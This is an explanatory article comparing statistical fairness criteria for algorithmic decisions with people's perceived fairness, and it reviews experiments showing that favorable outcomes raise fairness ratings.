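# Perceived and measured fairness in algorithmic decisions, and the outcome favorability bias

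## Measured fairness and perceived fairness

Banks, employers, courts and welfare offices use algorithms to make decisions about people, or to advise the officials who make them. Two research traditions study whether these decisions are fair. Computer scientists and statisticians define a criterion, such as equal error rates across groups, and measure a system's fairness by how far its decisions satisfy that criterion. Psychologists and management scholars study perceived fairness by asking people how fair a decision or procedure was, usually on a rating scale. Measured and perceived fairness can differ. One strong reason is the outcome favorability bias, people's tendency to rate a system as fairer because it decided in their favor.

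Suppose a bank's scoring system rejects a woman's loan application. An auditor has already examined the system and passed it because, among people who would repay, it approves the same share in every demographic group, and the same holds among people who would not. The woman is the decision subject, researchers' term for the person about whom an algorithm makes or informs a decision. She thinks the rejection is unfair, and she could think so even if she understood the audit and the auditor made no mistake.

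### Four criteria and one example

Suppose 200 people apply to this bank for a loan, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Sixty of the applicants in group A would repay, compared with 30 in group B. A group's base rate is the share of its applicants who would repay. In both groups, the system approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
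| Approved, would repay | 54 | 27 |
| Approved, would not repay | 8 | 14 |
| Rejected, would repay | 6 | 3 |
| Rejected, would not repay | 32 | 56 |
| Approval rate | 62% | 41% |
| Accuracy (correct decisions) | 86% | 83% |
| Precision (approved applicants who repay) | 87% | 66% |

Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval and Y = 1 for a person who would repay. Demographic parity requires the same overall approval rate in each group:

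Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | B)

The system fails because the rates are 62% and 41%. It also falls short of the "80% rule" from American discrimination law, which says the lower rate should be at least four fifths of the higher. Here the lower rate is 66% of the higher.

People disagree about whether that failure is a problem. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity. It constrains only the totals, so a bank could select carefully in group A, select at random in group B, and still comply. It also rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. A system that approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 60 in group A and 30 in group B. Approving 62 people in group B would mean lending to at least 32 who would default, and approving only 41 in group A would mean refusing at least 19 who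 would repay.

Their own proposal is equalized odds, the criterion in the audit above:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The system is designed to meet the criterion, approving 90% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones. A perfect predictor would also meet it. Hardt and colleagues consider this an advantage of the criterion, because a lender can then move toward fairness by predicting better.

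However, an auditor can compute equalized odds only with reliable data on who is qualified, as *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) points out, and a real bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Demographic parity doesn't require this data, which is one reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. Equalized odds is also morally worrying if past mistreatment helped bring group B's base rate down to 30, because the measure doesn't correct for that mistreatment.

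Overall accuracy equality asks only that the system be right equally often in each group:

Pr(Ŷ = Y | A) = Pr(Ŷ = Y | B)

Under a strict reading, the example fails this criterion by three points, 86% against 83%, though an auditor who allowed a small tolerance would pass it. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, note that few people use the criterion because it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. In this example, the mix of mistakes differs between the groups, since the system wrongly refuses six people and makes eight bad loans in group A, but wrongly refuses three people and makes fourteen bad loans in group B.

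Equal precision, which the technical literature calls predictive parity, starts from the decision and looks at what follows:

Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A) = Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, B)

Of the 62 approved applicants in group A, 54 repay (87%), compared with 27 of the 41 in group B (66%). A loan officer who knew these figures would have reason to distrust approvals in group B, even though the system's error rates are the same for both groups.

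The same set of 200 decisions therefore passes one test, narrowly fails another and clearly fails two. This pattern also appears outside examples with round numbers. In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) tested a single credit classifier against many published definitions. The classifier passed equal precision and overall accuracy equality, but failed demographic parity and equalized odds.

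### Why the criteria conflict

A little algebra shows where the trouble comes from. Let p be a group's base rate, t the approval rate among its qualified members and f the approval rate among its unqualified members. Then

approval rate = f + (t − f)p

precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f, here 0.9 and 0.2. The base rate p can still differ. If p is 0.6 in one group and 0.3 in the other, their approval rates are 62% and 41%, and their precision is 87% and 66%. When base rates differ, approval rates match only if t equals f, which makes the system no better than a lottery. Precision matches only if the system approves no unqualified applicants or no qualified ones.

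The bank could equalize precision by using better data on group B to cut its bad loans there from fourteen to four. Precision in group B would then be 27/31, the same as in group A. But an unqualified applicant would have a 20% chance of a loan in group A and about a 6% chance in group B, which would violate equalized odds, and the gap in approvals would widen to 62 against 31.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that no method of assigning risk scores can meet three fairness conditions at once unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The first condition is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that about 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 turn out to have the predicted property in either group. The second is that people who have the property receive the same average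 score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for people who lack it. The theorem applies whether an algorithm or a committee assigns the scores. Even a method that only nearly meets all three conditions needs nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

The best-known instance is the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organization ProPublica reported that the tool more often overstated the risk of Black defendants and understated the risk of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, which in this setting means that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both sides were right about the numbers. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Alexandra Chouldechova showed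 that the unequal error rates follow directly from applying a tool with predictive parity to groups that reoffend at different rates. She also showed that these unequal errors can lead to unequal punishment when courts penalize high-risk defendants more strictly.

In later work, *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions* covers seven common criteria and finds seven pairs and five triples that a system can satisfy together. None of these twelve sets can be extended with another of the seven criteria. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a system as fair, but also that a predictor can be approximately fair and still informative. The loss of fairness grows with the gap between base rates.

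Another possible way to make equal error rates compatible with equal precision is to bring the groups' base rates together. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who adjust their conduct to what is at stake, so an institution can equalize base rates through the rewards it attaches to its decisions. But if one group finds it systematically harder to comply, the institution has to set different stakes for the two groups, which many people would call unfair in itself.

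"Actual fairness" therefore always means fairness by some stated criterion. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, sees less room to choose that criterion. He separates the fairness of a computational procedure from distributive justice, and argues that procedural fairness rests on a single formal criterion. If he is right, many of the conflicts are between procedure and distribution, and not all the criteria are competing definitions of the same thing. An auditor would still have to say which criterion a system had passed, because readers of a report that only called the 62-and-41 system "fair" could not tell.

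### What people rate

The study of perceived fairness is older than the study of algorithms and comes mostly from workplace research. *Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001), a review of 183 studies, explains that this tradition counts an act as just if most people perceive it to be so. There is no formula that could show their ratings to be right or wrong. Researchers look for the features of a decision that affect people's fairness ratings and sort them into four dimensions.

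Distributive fairness, or outcome fairness, concerns the result of a decision. The psychologist J. Stacy Adams argued in 1965 that people compare the ratio of what they get out to what they put in with somebody else's ratio. Other writers added equality and need as standards that suit some settings better. Procedural fairness concerns how the decision is made. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who studied legal disputes in the 1970s, found that disputants would give up control over the verdict if they kept control over presenting their case. Gerald Leventhal later listed six criteria for a fair procedure. It should be consistent, unbiased, accurate, correctable and ethical, and it should take account of the views of the people it affects.

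The remaining two dimensions concern how people are treated during the procedure. Interpersonal fairness means treating them with politeness and respect, and informational fairness means giving them an adequate and truthful explanation.

The most widely used measure of perceived fairness is a questionnaire that Jason Colquitt published in 2001. Respondents answer each item on a scale from 1 ("to a very small extent") to 5 ("to a very large extent"). The distributive items cover whether their outcome is justified, given their performance. The procedural items cover whether they could express their views, whether the procedure was consistent and free of bias, and whether they could appeal. The interpersonal items cover whether the person in charge treated them politely, and the informational items cover whether that person was candid and explained the procedure thoroughly.

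These items suit a supervisor better than a scoring system, and researchers have not always adapted them in the same way. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviews 39 studies with more than 25,000 observations. It reports that some researchers have redefined interpersonal fairness, which normally concerns polite treatment, as whether the system respects privacy and leaves protected data alone. Several computer science studies reduce procedural fairness to the choice of input features, while social scientists usually include consistency and the chance to have a decision revoked, so two studies can report scores for "procedural fairness" that measure different things.

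Colquitt, Long and colleagues (2015) point out in *Adding the “In” to Justice* that the original questionnaire measures how far an authority followed the rules of fairness, but not how far it broke them. They interviewed 50 executive students twice, once about fair treatment by a supervisor and once about unfair treatment. The interviews about unfair treatment brought out more hostility, distraction and "it depends" answers. In a follow-up field study, a measure that included rule-breaking explained more of people's reactions than the existing scales did. This limitation matters for research on rejected applicants, because a rejected applicant may well want to report that someone wronged her, but the lowest answer available is that someone followed the rules "to a very small extent."

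Respondents' ratings of the four dimensions also overlap. Colquitt (2012), in *Organizational Justice*, puts the typical correlation between distributive and procedural ratings in the .50s, and between procedural and informational ratings in the .60s. Part of the overlap is probably real, since careful institutions tend to do several things well. Some of it may also arise because people judge a procedure as fairer when its outcome favors them.

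### Welcome and deserved

That last possibility depends on the distinction between outcome favorability and outcome fairness, which everyday speech tends to blur. Outcome favorability is how far a decision gave a person what she wanted. Outcome fairness is whether she deserved the outcome, or whether the benefit went to the right people. Colquitt describes the two as separate questions that people ask about any decision, "Was that good?" and "Was that fair?", and cites hundreds of studies in which the answers differ.

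In the loan example, whether applicants deserve a decision can differ from whether they welcome it. Suppose the people who deserve a loan are those who would repay it. Of the 200 applicants, 81 receive a loan they deserve, 22 receive one they do not deserve, 88 are refused a loan they do not deserve, and nine are refused one they do. If people rated outcome fairness by desert alone, the 22 would rate their decision low and the 88 would rate theirs high. An outcome favorability bias would raise the ratings of the 22 and lower those of the 88. Repayment is only one standard of desert. An applicant who needs the money for medical treatment might think need should count for more, and her complaint would then be about the standard and not merely about having lost.

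The audit captures none of this. Hardt and colleagues call criteria like theirs "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of group, decision and true outcome, and not on which features the system used or how it reached its predictions. Two banks with identical tables would get identical results, even if one explained each rejection and heard appeals while the other sent a form letter. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) argues from the applicant's side that formal metrics are somewhat related to distributive fairness but tend to miss respectful treatment, adequate explanation and the right to contest a decision. Applicants also see only their own decision, not the 200 that the auditor sees.

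Measured and perceived fairness can therefore combine in four ways. A system that satisfies its fairness criterion may seem fair to the people it decides about, or it may seem unfair, as it did to the woman at the start. Lindermayr and colleagues argue that people will not trust or accept a system that meets its criterion but seems unfair, although their conceptual framework is at an early stage and they have not yet tested it.

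In the third combination, the system violates the criterion but an applicant considers it fair. Suppose the bank's system began to approve only 60% of the qualified applicants in group B while still approving 90% in group A. It would violate equalized odds, but an applicant from group B who got her loan would have no way of seeing that and little reason to look. In the fourth combination, the system violates the criterion and a rejected applicant calls it unfair. The auditor and the applicant then agree, but perhaps only by coincidence, since she might also have called it unfair before the change.

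Which of the four categories a system falls into depends on the criterion and on whom the researcher asks. Under the 62-and-41 system, 103 people get a loan and 97 do not, and those who get one may well disagree with those who don't about whether the system is fair.

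## How much a favorable outcome raises fairness ratings

A bank could not measure this disagreement just by surveying its customers, because approved and rejected applicants differ in more than the decision. The approved ones probably have better credit histories and may have thought better of the bank to begin with. To isolate the effect of the outcome, researchers have to assign approvals and rejections at random while participants believe that an algorithm is deciding. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) did this in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. In the same experiment, they varied how unequally the algorithm treated demographic groups, so they could compare the effect of a person's own outcome with the effect of group bias.

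### Random passes and failures

The participants worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Amazon gives some workers a "Masters" qualification, which gives them access to tasks that usually pay better, but does not disclose exactly how it chooses them. In early 2019, Wang and colleagues recruited 590 workers in the United States and told them that Mechanical Turk was trying out a new algorithm for awarding the qualification. They dropped 11 people who failed an attention check, leaving 579.

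Each worker read a description of how the organization built the algorithm and then saw its error rates by gender, age and race. Some workers saw nearly equal rates, all between 6.2% and 6.5%. Others saw rates of 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and 1.2% for people under 25 and 9.8% for people over 45. In this second set, the rate was 0.7% for white people and about 6% or more for every other racial group in the table. The first set roughly satisfies overall accuracy equality, which the second violates. Workers had to answer quiz questions about what they had read correctly before they could continue.

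They then said whether they expected to pass, and 426 said yes. Each worker entered an ID, supposedly so that the algorithm could look up their work history. There was no algorithm, and the researchers randomly passed 292 workers and failed 287. Finally, the workers rated six statements, such as "the process described is fair", on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged each worker's ratings into one score for perceived fairness. The mean score was 4.0, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

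Failing lowered the score by 1.03 points (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). Unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40 points (0.18 to 0.62). Both estimates come from the same regression:

rating = 4.278 + 0.655E − 1.034F − 0.396B

E is 1 for a worker who expected to pass, F is 1 for a worker who failed, and B is 1 for a worker who saw unequal error rates. Otherwise each is 0. For workers who expected to pass, the equation gives these predicted ratings:

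| | Equal error rates | Unequal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 4.93 | 4.54 |
| Failed | 3.90 | 3.50 |

For workers who expected to fail, every figure is about 0.66 lower.

Workers who passed under the biased system rated its fairness at 4.54, higher than the 3.90 that workers who failed gave the unbiased system. The researchers randomized both the outcome and the system's bias, and a rough 95% interval for the 0.64-point gap runs from 0.33 to 0.95. If one company surveyed only people who passed under its biased system, and a competitor surveyed only people who failed under its unbiased one, the biased system would look fairer.

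The outcome still explains only a small part of the variation in fairness scores. Adding it to a model that already includes bias and expectations explains a further 12%, compared with 2% for adding bias to a model that already includes the outcome and expectations. More than four fifths of the variation comes from other factors.

### Testing the comparison

Wang and colleagues report no model with an interaction between outcome and bias, so the four predictions assume that unequal error rates lower ratings by 0.40 points whether a worker passed or failed. But workers who passed may have stopped caring about the error rates. If bias had no effect on their ratings and lowered the ratings of workers who failed by 0.79 points, the average effect would be the same. Workers who passed would then give ratings of about 4.7 under either system, while those who failed would give about 4.1 under the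 unbiased system and 3.3 under the biased one. The main comparison, between passing under the biased system and failing under the unbiased one, would still show a gap of 0.64 points, because with groups of roughly equal size an interaction shifts both of those ratings by the same amount. Without the interaction, though, we can't tell whether a favorable outcome makes people overlook bias, which an auditor might care about more.

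A more serious limitation is that the experiment tested only one level of bias. Workers saw either equal error rates or one fixed set of unequal rates, and the researchers acknowledge that larger or smaller differences might change the ranking. An error rate of 40% for women might well have lowered fairness ratings more than failing did. The finding that outcomes matter more than bias is therefore specific to the rates tested.

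Workers also could not tell whom the errors harmed. A 10.7% error rate for women could mean that the algorithm often fails women who deserve to pass or often passes women who deserve to fail. People struggle even with more specific figures. In *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings*, Utz (2024) showed participants the share of each group that had wrongly received a loan. When this share was higher for men, 47% of participants correctly answered that the algorithm favored men, but 29% thought it favored women. When the shares were almost the same, only 30% said that it treated all groups equally. If workers on Mechanical Turk were similarly confused, the figure of 0.40 partly reflects that the tables were harder to understand than a pass or fail result.

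The order of events may also have increased the outcome's influence on ratings relative to the error rates. Workers saw the error rates early and learned their own result just before they rated the system. Wang and colleagues note that some workers may have forgotten details of the description by then.

The estimate for bias has another problem. The researchers showed workers the error rates, asked whether they expected to pass, and then controlled for the answer. One woman over 54 wrote that she expected to fail because the system put her at two disadvantages. For workers like her, bias lowered the fairness rating partly by lowering the expectation of passing, and controlling for expectations removes that part of the effect. The correction is probably small. If the table of unequal error rates reduced the share of workers who expected to pass by 20 percentage points, the drop in ratings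 due to bias would rise from 0.40 to about 0.53, still around half the drop due to failing.

### Who built the system

The descriptions of the algorithm varied in four ways. The organization either published details such as the algorithm's features and accuracy or published nothing. The builders were the organization's own computer scientists, those scientists and other Mechanical Turk staff, or an outside company. The algorithm used either machine learning or rules written by experts. It either made the final decision or passed its result to staff who considered each case.

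None of these features had a detectable effect on the average rating, and together they explained less than 1% of the variation. The estimates also rule out large effects, since none of the 95% intervals reaches half the size of the drop in ratings from failing. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers may not have believed the descriptions, or may not have known what to conclude from them. Workers' comments support the second explanation. One wanted human oversight to make the process fairer, while another thought it was somewhat fair because it left no room for an Amazon employee to make a mistake.

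However, the effect of bias on fairness ratings depended strongly on who had built the algorithm. The researchers' interaction model, averaged over the other features, implies that unequal error rates lowered ratings by about 1.05 points when an outside company had built it, but by less than 0.1 points when the organization had built it in-house, with or without other staff. Failing lowered ratings by about 1.16 points in the outsourced version, so bias and outcome mattered about equally for roughly a third of the workers. The overall bias effect of 0.40 points is an average of one large effect and two that are close to zero.

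This also helps explain why who built the algorithm made no difference on average. Among workers who passed, the model's estimated fairness rating was 0.61 points lower for the in-house computer scientists than for the outside company when error rates were equal, but 0.36 points higher when they were unequal. These differences partly cancel out. The researchers speculate that workers assumed an in-house team had a good reason for the unequal rates, such as higher overall accuracy, but did not trust an outside company to have their interests in mind.

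Publishing details of the algorithm made the penalty for bias 0.49 points larger, perhaps because openness led workers to expect more fairness. This result is less certain because the model contains ten interactions with outcome or bias, and the one for transparency is weak enough that it could have arisen by chance across so many tests. The two for outsourcing are much stronger but also need replication.

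No feature reliably changed how much failing lowered fairness ratings. Case-by-case review by staff came closest, but in the undesired direction. Failing lowered ratings by about 0.42 points more when staff considered each case, with an interval that just includes zero.

### Education and gender

Failing lowered some workers' fairness ratings more than others'. The drop was 1.14 points larger for workers without a bachelor's degree than for those with more than a bachelor's degree. The corresponding difference for workers with only a bachelor's degree was 0.72 points, but its interval includes zero. The drop was also 0.56 points larger for women than for men. Workers with low computer literacy gave ratings 0.29 points lower overall, but the outcome did not affect them more strongly than other workers.

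Wang and colleagues conclude that the most educated workers barely changed their ratings in response to the outcome, and suggest that education can help people think beyond their own interests. The evidence is thin. Only 70 workers had more than a bachelor's degree, so about 35 of them passed and 35 failed. The margin of error on the effect of failing is therefore roughly 0.7 points, and the study could easily have missed a true loss of half a point. The researchers also tested 22 interactions between personal characteristics and the outcome or the bias. Three were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Workers with postgraduate education may also differ from the others in income or in how much they needed the qualification, which could explain the result.

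The biased algorithm made four times as many errors about women as about men, yet women did not lower their fairness ratings noticeably more than men did. Utz predicted that women, out of self-interest, would rate an algorithm that favored men as less fair than men would, but did not find this either. Being in a group that an algorithm treats worse is evidently different from personally receiving a bad decision. The outcome favorability bias concerns the personal decision, so experiments on group membership cannot be used to measure it.

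### Separate ratings for procedure and result

Workers in the Mechanical Turk experiment rated statements about whether the process was fair to job-seekers, was fair to the employer, would lead to great hiring decisions, and would make mistakes. The answers were consistent enough to average, but the average cannot show whether failing changed workers' views of the procedure, the result or the quality of the algorithm.

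Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, measured procedural and distributive fairness separately. Their 929 participants were close to representative of German adults in age, gender and education. Each participant went through four scenarios in which an AI system allocated work tasks, working-time arrangements, garden plots or kindergarten places. The researchers told participants that 40 other people were taking part at the same time, and a countdown timer gave the impression that these people were joining. In each scenario, participants entered their preferences and other relevant information, then learned whether the system had given them their preferred option or an alternative. Each participant got the preferred option in two randomly chosen scenarios.

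Participants answered the fairness questions on a German version of Colquitt's questionnaire, and they also rated the system in other ways:

| Rating | Scale | Gain from a favorable outcome (95% interval) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive fairness | 1–5 | 1.44 (1.36 to 1.52) | reported as infinite |
| Procedural fairness | 1–5 | 0.83 (0.77 to 0.89) | about 3 × 10¹⁵³ |
| Acceptance of the decision | 1–5 | 0.69 (0.62 to 0.75) | about 8 × 10¹⁵⁹ |
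| Trust in the system | 1–5 | 0.65 (0.59 to 0.71) | about 4 × 10¹⁵⁵ |
| Intention to use the system | 1–7 | 0.86 (0.77 to 0.96) | about 5 × 10¹⁶¹ |

A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable under a model with the effect as under a model without it. The Bayes factors in the table are large enough to leave no doubt that the effect exists in these data, but they do not reliably indicate its size. The Bayes factor for trust is about a hundred times the one for procedural fairness, although the effect on trust is smaller.

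The gain of 1.44 points in distributive fairness is hard to interpret because distributive questions are about the result itself, and a participant who asked for one garden plot and got another may believe that she deserved the first. The gain of 0.83 points in procedural fairness is a clearer sign of bias. Whether participants got what they wanted was random and unrelated to how the system supposedly worked, so they had no good reason to think the procedure fairer when it gave them their preferred option.

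Because the scales differ, effects should be compared as a percentage of each scale's range. Failing changed ratings by 17% of the range in the Mechanical Turk experiment. In Germany, the outcome changed procedural ratings by 21% and distributive ratings by 36%. Part of the difference may come from the study designs, since each Mechanical Turk worker received only one result, while the German participants could compare scenarios in which they got their wish with scenarios in which they did not.

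Esch and colleagues also varied how much they explained about the system. Some participants got no explanation, some got a short summary of the factors involved, and some got a technical account with a diagram of a neural network. The level of explanation did not affect either fairness rating or change the effect of the outcome on them. The type of task mattered a little. Before each decision, participants rated the task on a scale from "entirely human" to "entirely mechanical". A rating one standard deviation more mechanical was associated with 0.09 points more procedural fairness and 0.11 points more distributive fairness, far less than the effect of the outcome. The link with distributive fairness was stronger after an unfavorable outcome, so unfavorable outcomes lowered that rating somewhat less in tasks that participants considered more mechanical. The effect of the outcome on procedural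 fairness did not depend on the type of task.

The four scenarios offer little evidence that the outcome matters more when people find a scenario personally relevant. Participants rated kindergarten places as the least relevant and working-time arrangements as the most relevant. The effect of a favorable outcome on distributive fairness ratings was 0.19 points larger for garden plots than for kindergarten places. For tasks at work, which participants found more relevant than either, the effect was 0.23 points smaller than for kindergarten places. The researchers saw no systematic pattern in these differences.

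The effect was strikingly large given that the participants knew the decisions about kindergarten places were hypothetical and would not affect them. Its size might be different for people with something at stake. The researchers did not vary how the system treated demographic groups, so their results cannot confirm or refute the finding that outcomes count for more than bias.

### Outcomes with something at stake

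The evidence was limited for some time. When Starke and colleagues searched the literature in March 2021, only two of the 39 studies they reviewed had found that people judge algorithms as fairer when the outcome benefits them, and one of them was the Mechanical Turk experiment. Some later researchers have studied decisions with real consequences instead of hypothetical ones.

Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied 329 students in 39 courses at a German university. At the start of each course, the students entered their preferences for presentation or project topics in an online tool. Some lecturers said an AI would allocate the topics, and others said they would do it themselves. The same matching algorithm allocated the topics in every course, and the lecturers who said they would do it themselves paused for two or three minutes to make this believable.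 In about half of the courses, lecturers also told the students that the process was fair.

Neither the supposed decision-maker nor the assurance of fairness affected the fairness ratings. For overall fairness, the data were about five times as likely if each factor had no effect as if it had one. Students' ratings of how favorable their topic was, on a scale from 1 to 5, were closely associated with all four dimensions of perceived fairness. The association was strongest for distributive fairness, but students who liked their topic also gave higher ratings for how politely they had been treated and how well the process had been explained.

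This study shows the association in a real setting, but it cannot show how much the outcome itself raised fairness ratings. The researchers did not randomize favorability but asked students about it after the allocation, in the same survey as the fairness questions. A student who considered the process unfair may have liked her topic less for that reason, and a student in a good mood may have rated everything highly. The tool had already recorded each student's preferences, so the rank of the topic a student received would have been less open to these problems. Esch and colleagues describe their favorability measure as a subjective evaluation. They report the association as Bayes factors, without a slope to compare with the 0.83 points from the hypothetical allocations.

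In an experiment reported in *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2025) put 556 Americans into online teams of three and asked each team to identify a robber among five cartoon suspects. They told participants that a manager, described as either a human or an AI, would give the best player an extra £0.50. There was no manager, and the researchers picked the winner at random. Participants who received the award rated the manager as fairer, more competent and more trustworthy than those who did not.

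The size of the effect depended on how the researchers presented the manager. Managers labeled male gained more in the ratings from giving an award and lost less from withholding one. Ratings dropped most when an AI manager labeled female gave the award to someone else, although the differences between managers here were statistically significant only among male participants. Two systems that make the same random decisions can therefore get different fairness ratings from the people they disappoint, just because one has a woman's name or picture. The regressions split the effect by the manager's type and gender, so there is no single figure to compare with the 1.03 points on Mechanical Turk.

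Expectations matter too, though the evidence is stronger in some studies than in others. Among Mechanical Turk workers, failing lowered fairness ratings whether they had expected to pass or fail. The evidence was stronger for those who had expected to pass, but that group was almost three times as large, so this does not prove that they reacted more strongly. Cui and Yasseri tested the question more directly by asking participants to rate their own and their teammates' contributions before the winner was announced. Participants who thought they had contributed more than their teammates but missed out on the award gave the manager lower fairness ratings, whether the manager was presented as a human or an AI. These participants may have been protecting their pride, but any who really were the best player were also right that the manager chose the wrong person.

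## Why people judge favorable outcomes fairer

Linda Skitka, Jennifer Winquist and Susan Hutchinson concluded from a 2003 meta-analysis of 89 studies that outcome favorability and outcome fairness are separate constructs. If calling a decision fair only meant liking it, the workers who failed the Mechanical Turk test would just have been reporting their disappointment, and there would be little left to explain. According to Wang and colleagues, the meta-analysis also found that favorability explains 7% of the variation in employees' commitment to their organization and 24% of the variation in satisfaction with a task, which correspond to correlations of about 0.26 and 0.49.

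Neither figure concerns fairness ratings, and two separate constructs can still influence each other. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) argue that researchers can't study outcomes and procedures separately, because people's reaction to each depends on the other. Psychologists have proposed several ways a favorable outcome could raise fairness ratings, and not all of them involve a mistake.

### Choosing the rule that pays more

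There is usually more than one reasonable rule for dividing something, and people tend to prefer the one that gives them more. David Messick and Keith Sentis showed this in a 1979 questionnaire about pay, described in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992). Some respondents imagined that they had worked ten hours and that another person had worked seven and received $25. On average, they thought they should get $35.24, or $10.24 more for the three extra hours. Others imagined that they had worked the seven hours for $25, and they thought the person who had worked ten should get $30.29, or $5.29 more.

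The person who worked longer would get $25 under equal pay and $35.71 under equal hourly pay. Respondents who had worked longer asked for almost exactly the second amount, while the average answer from those who had worked less was about halfway between the two. That average could mean that everyone compromised or that half chose each rule. Messick and Sentis suggested that people tend to see equality as the right standard when they put in less effort and to favor proportional rewards when they put in more.

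Van Avermaet found a similar pattern in 1974 with real money. His participants filled in questionnaires, then received $7 and an envelope in which to send another participant a share. Those who had worked twice as long as the other person and completed twice as many sections kept $4.68, almost exactly the proportional two thirds. Those who had done half as much kept $3.33, which was close to an equal split and more than the proportional $2.33. But nobody had told the participants to take a fair share, so some may have kept more simply because they wanted the money.

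In Thompson and Loewenstein's first experiment, 42 business students negotiated a wage in pairs, with one student representing a union and the other representing management. Both read the same five-page case. Before negotiating, each privately wrote down what a neutral third party would consider a fair wage. The average was $10.61 on the union side and $10.46 on the management side. Each extra ten cents of disagreement within a pair about the fair wage went with about 1.4 more days of a simulated strike, which cost both sides money, before they settled.

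In a second experiment, 180 participants negotiated in pairs over teachers' salaries between $24,000 and $26,000. The teachers' and the school board's ideas of a fair salary differed by $355 when pairs were asked before negotiating and by $170 when they were asked afterwards. Half the pairs also read background information that people in a pretest had judged neutral. This information gave the teachers more to build a case from and raised the salary they thought fair from $25,122 to $25,273, but it had no reliable effect on the school board's side.

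The participants also remembered the facts selectively, recalling an average of 4.18 facts in favor of their own side and 3.52 in favor of the other. They did not rate their own side's facts as more important, so Thompson and Loewenstein lean toward memory as the explanation, though they allow that participants may have discounted the other side's facts while reading. Later evidence suggests that people also give their own side's arguments more weight. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reviews a 1993 experiment in which each side in a simulated lawsuit recalled more of its own arguments and also expected a judge to find them stronger.

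Agreement on the facts doesn't prevent the bias, and neither does a reward for accuracy. A series of experiments used 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Researchers randomly assigned participants to the role of plaintiff or defendant, asked them to guess what a judge had awarded, and offered a bonus for a close guess. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that the plaintiffs' guesses across this series averaged almost twice the defendants'. A difference in information could not explain the gap, because both sides had the same documents and knew it.

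When people learn their role also matters. Autor's lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe a version of the experiment in which some participants learned their role before reading the case and others only after reading it and writing down their judgments. The idea was that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they have made. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude from this line of work that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information and that it causes negotiations to fail. A loan applicant is like the participants who learned their role first, because she knows which decision she wants before she considers what a lender should count.

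Telling people about the bias did not help them correct for it, because they expected it in their opponent and thought themselves immune. When Babcock and colleagues instead asked people to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap between the two sides' guesses fell from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. Stark and Milyavsky tried the same exercise on 468 students from twelve American law schools. It reduced the bias in their predictions of the judge's award, but the bias in their judgments of a fair settlement persisted, perhaps because those judgments, unlike predictions, cannot be checked against a correct answer.

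### Overestimating one's own contribution

In Messick and Sentis's questionnaire the hours were fixed, so respondents could not have exaggerated their own work. In most real decisions they can. Equity theory, which grew out of J. Stacy Adams's idea that people compare ratios, treats a division between two people as fair when

outcome₁ / input₁ = outcome₂ / input₂

Each person has to estimate the inputs in the formula, and Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly found in 1979 that people overestimate their own. When they asked married couples how much of the housework each partner did, the two estimates generally added up to more than 100%. Suppose two colleagues each did half of a project, but each believes she did 60%. Both can apply the same rule honestly and conclude that they deserve 60% of a bonus, so an equal split will seem to both a sixth less than they earned.

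People may judge favorable outcomes fairer because they remember their own actions better than other people's, rather than out of vanity. Ross and Sicoly pointed out that people claim too much responsibility for bad events, such as arguments with their spouse, as well as good ones, which vanity would not explain. Similarly, a loan applicant remembers the bills she has paid on time and knows almost nothing about the other applicants.

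People can also disagree about what counts as an input. Thompson and Loewenstein quote an earlier account of equity theory in which one person thinks his distinguished family name entitles him to more and his partner disagrees. *Fairness Judgments*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, gives a more ordinary example. Most people don't think that someone who works 40 hours a week should earn twice as much as someone who works 20 hours with far more responsibility, but there is no formula for how much responsibility an hour is worth. An algorithm that combines dozens of features leaves even more room for disagreement.

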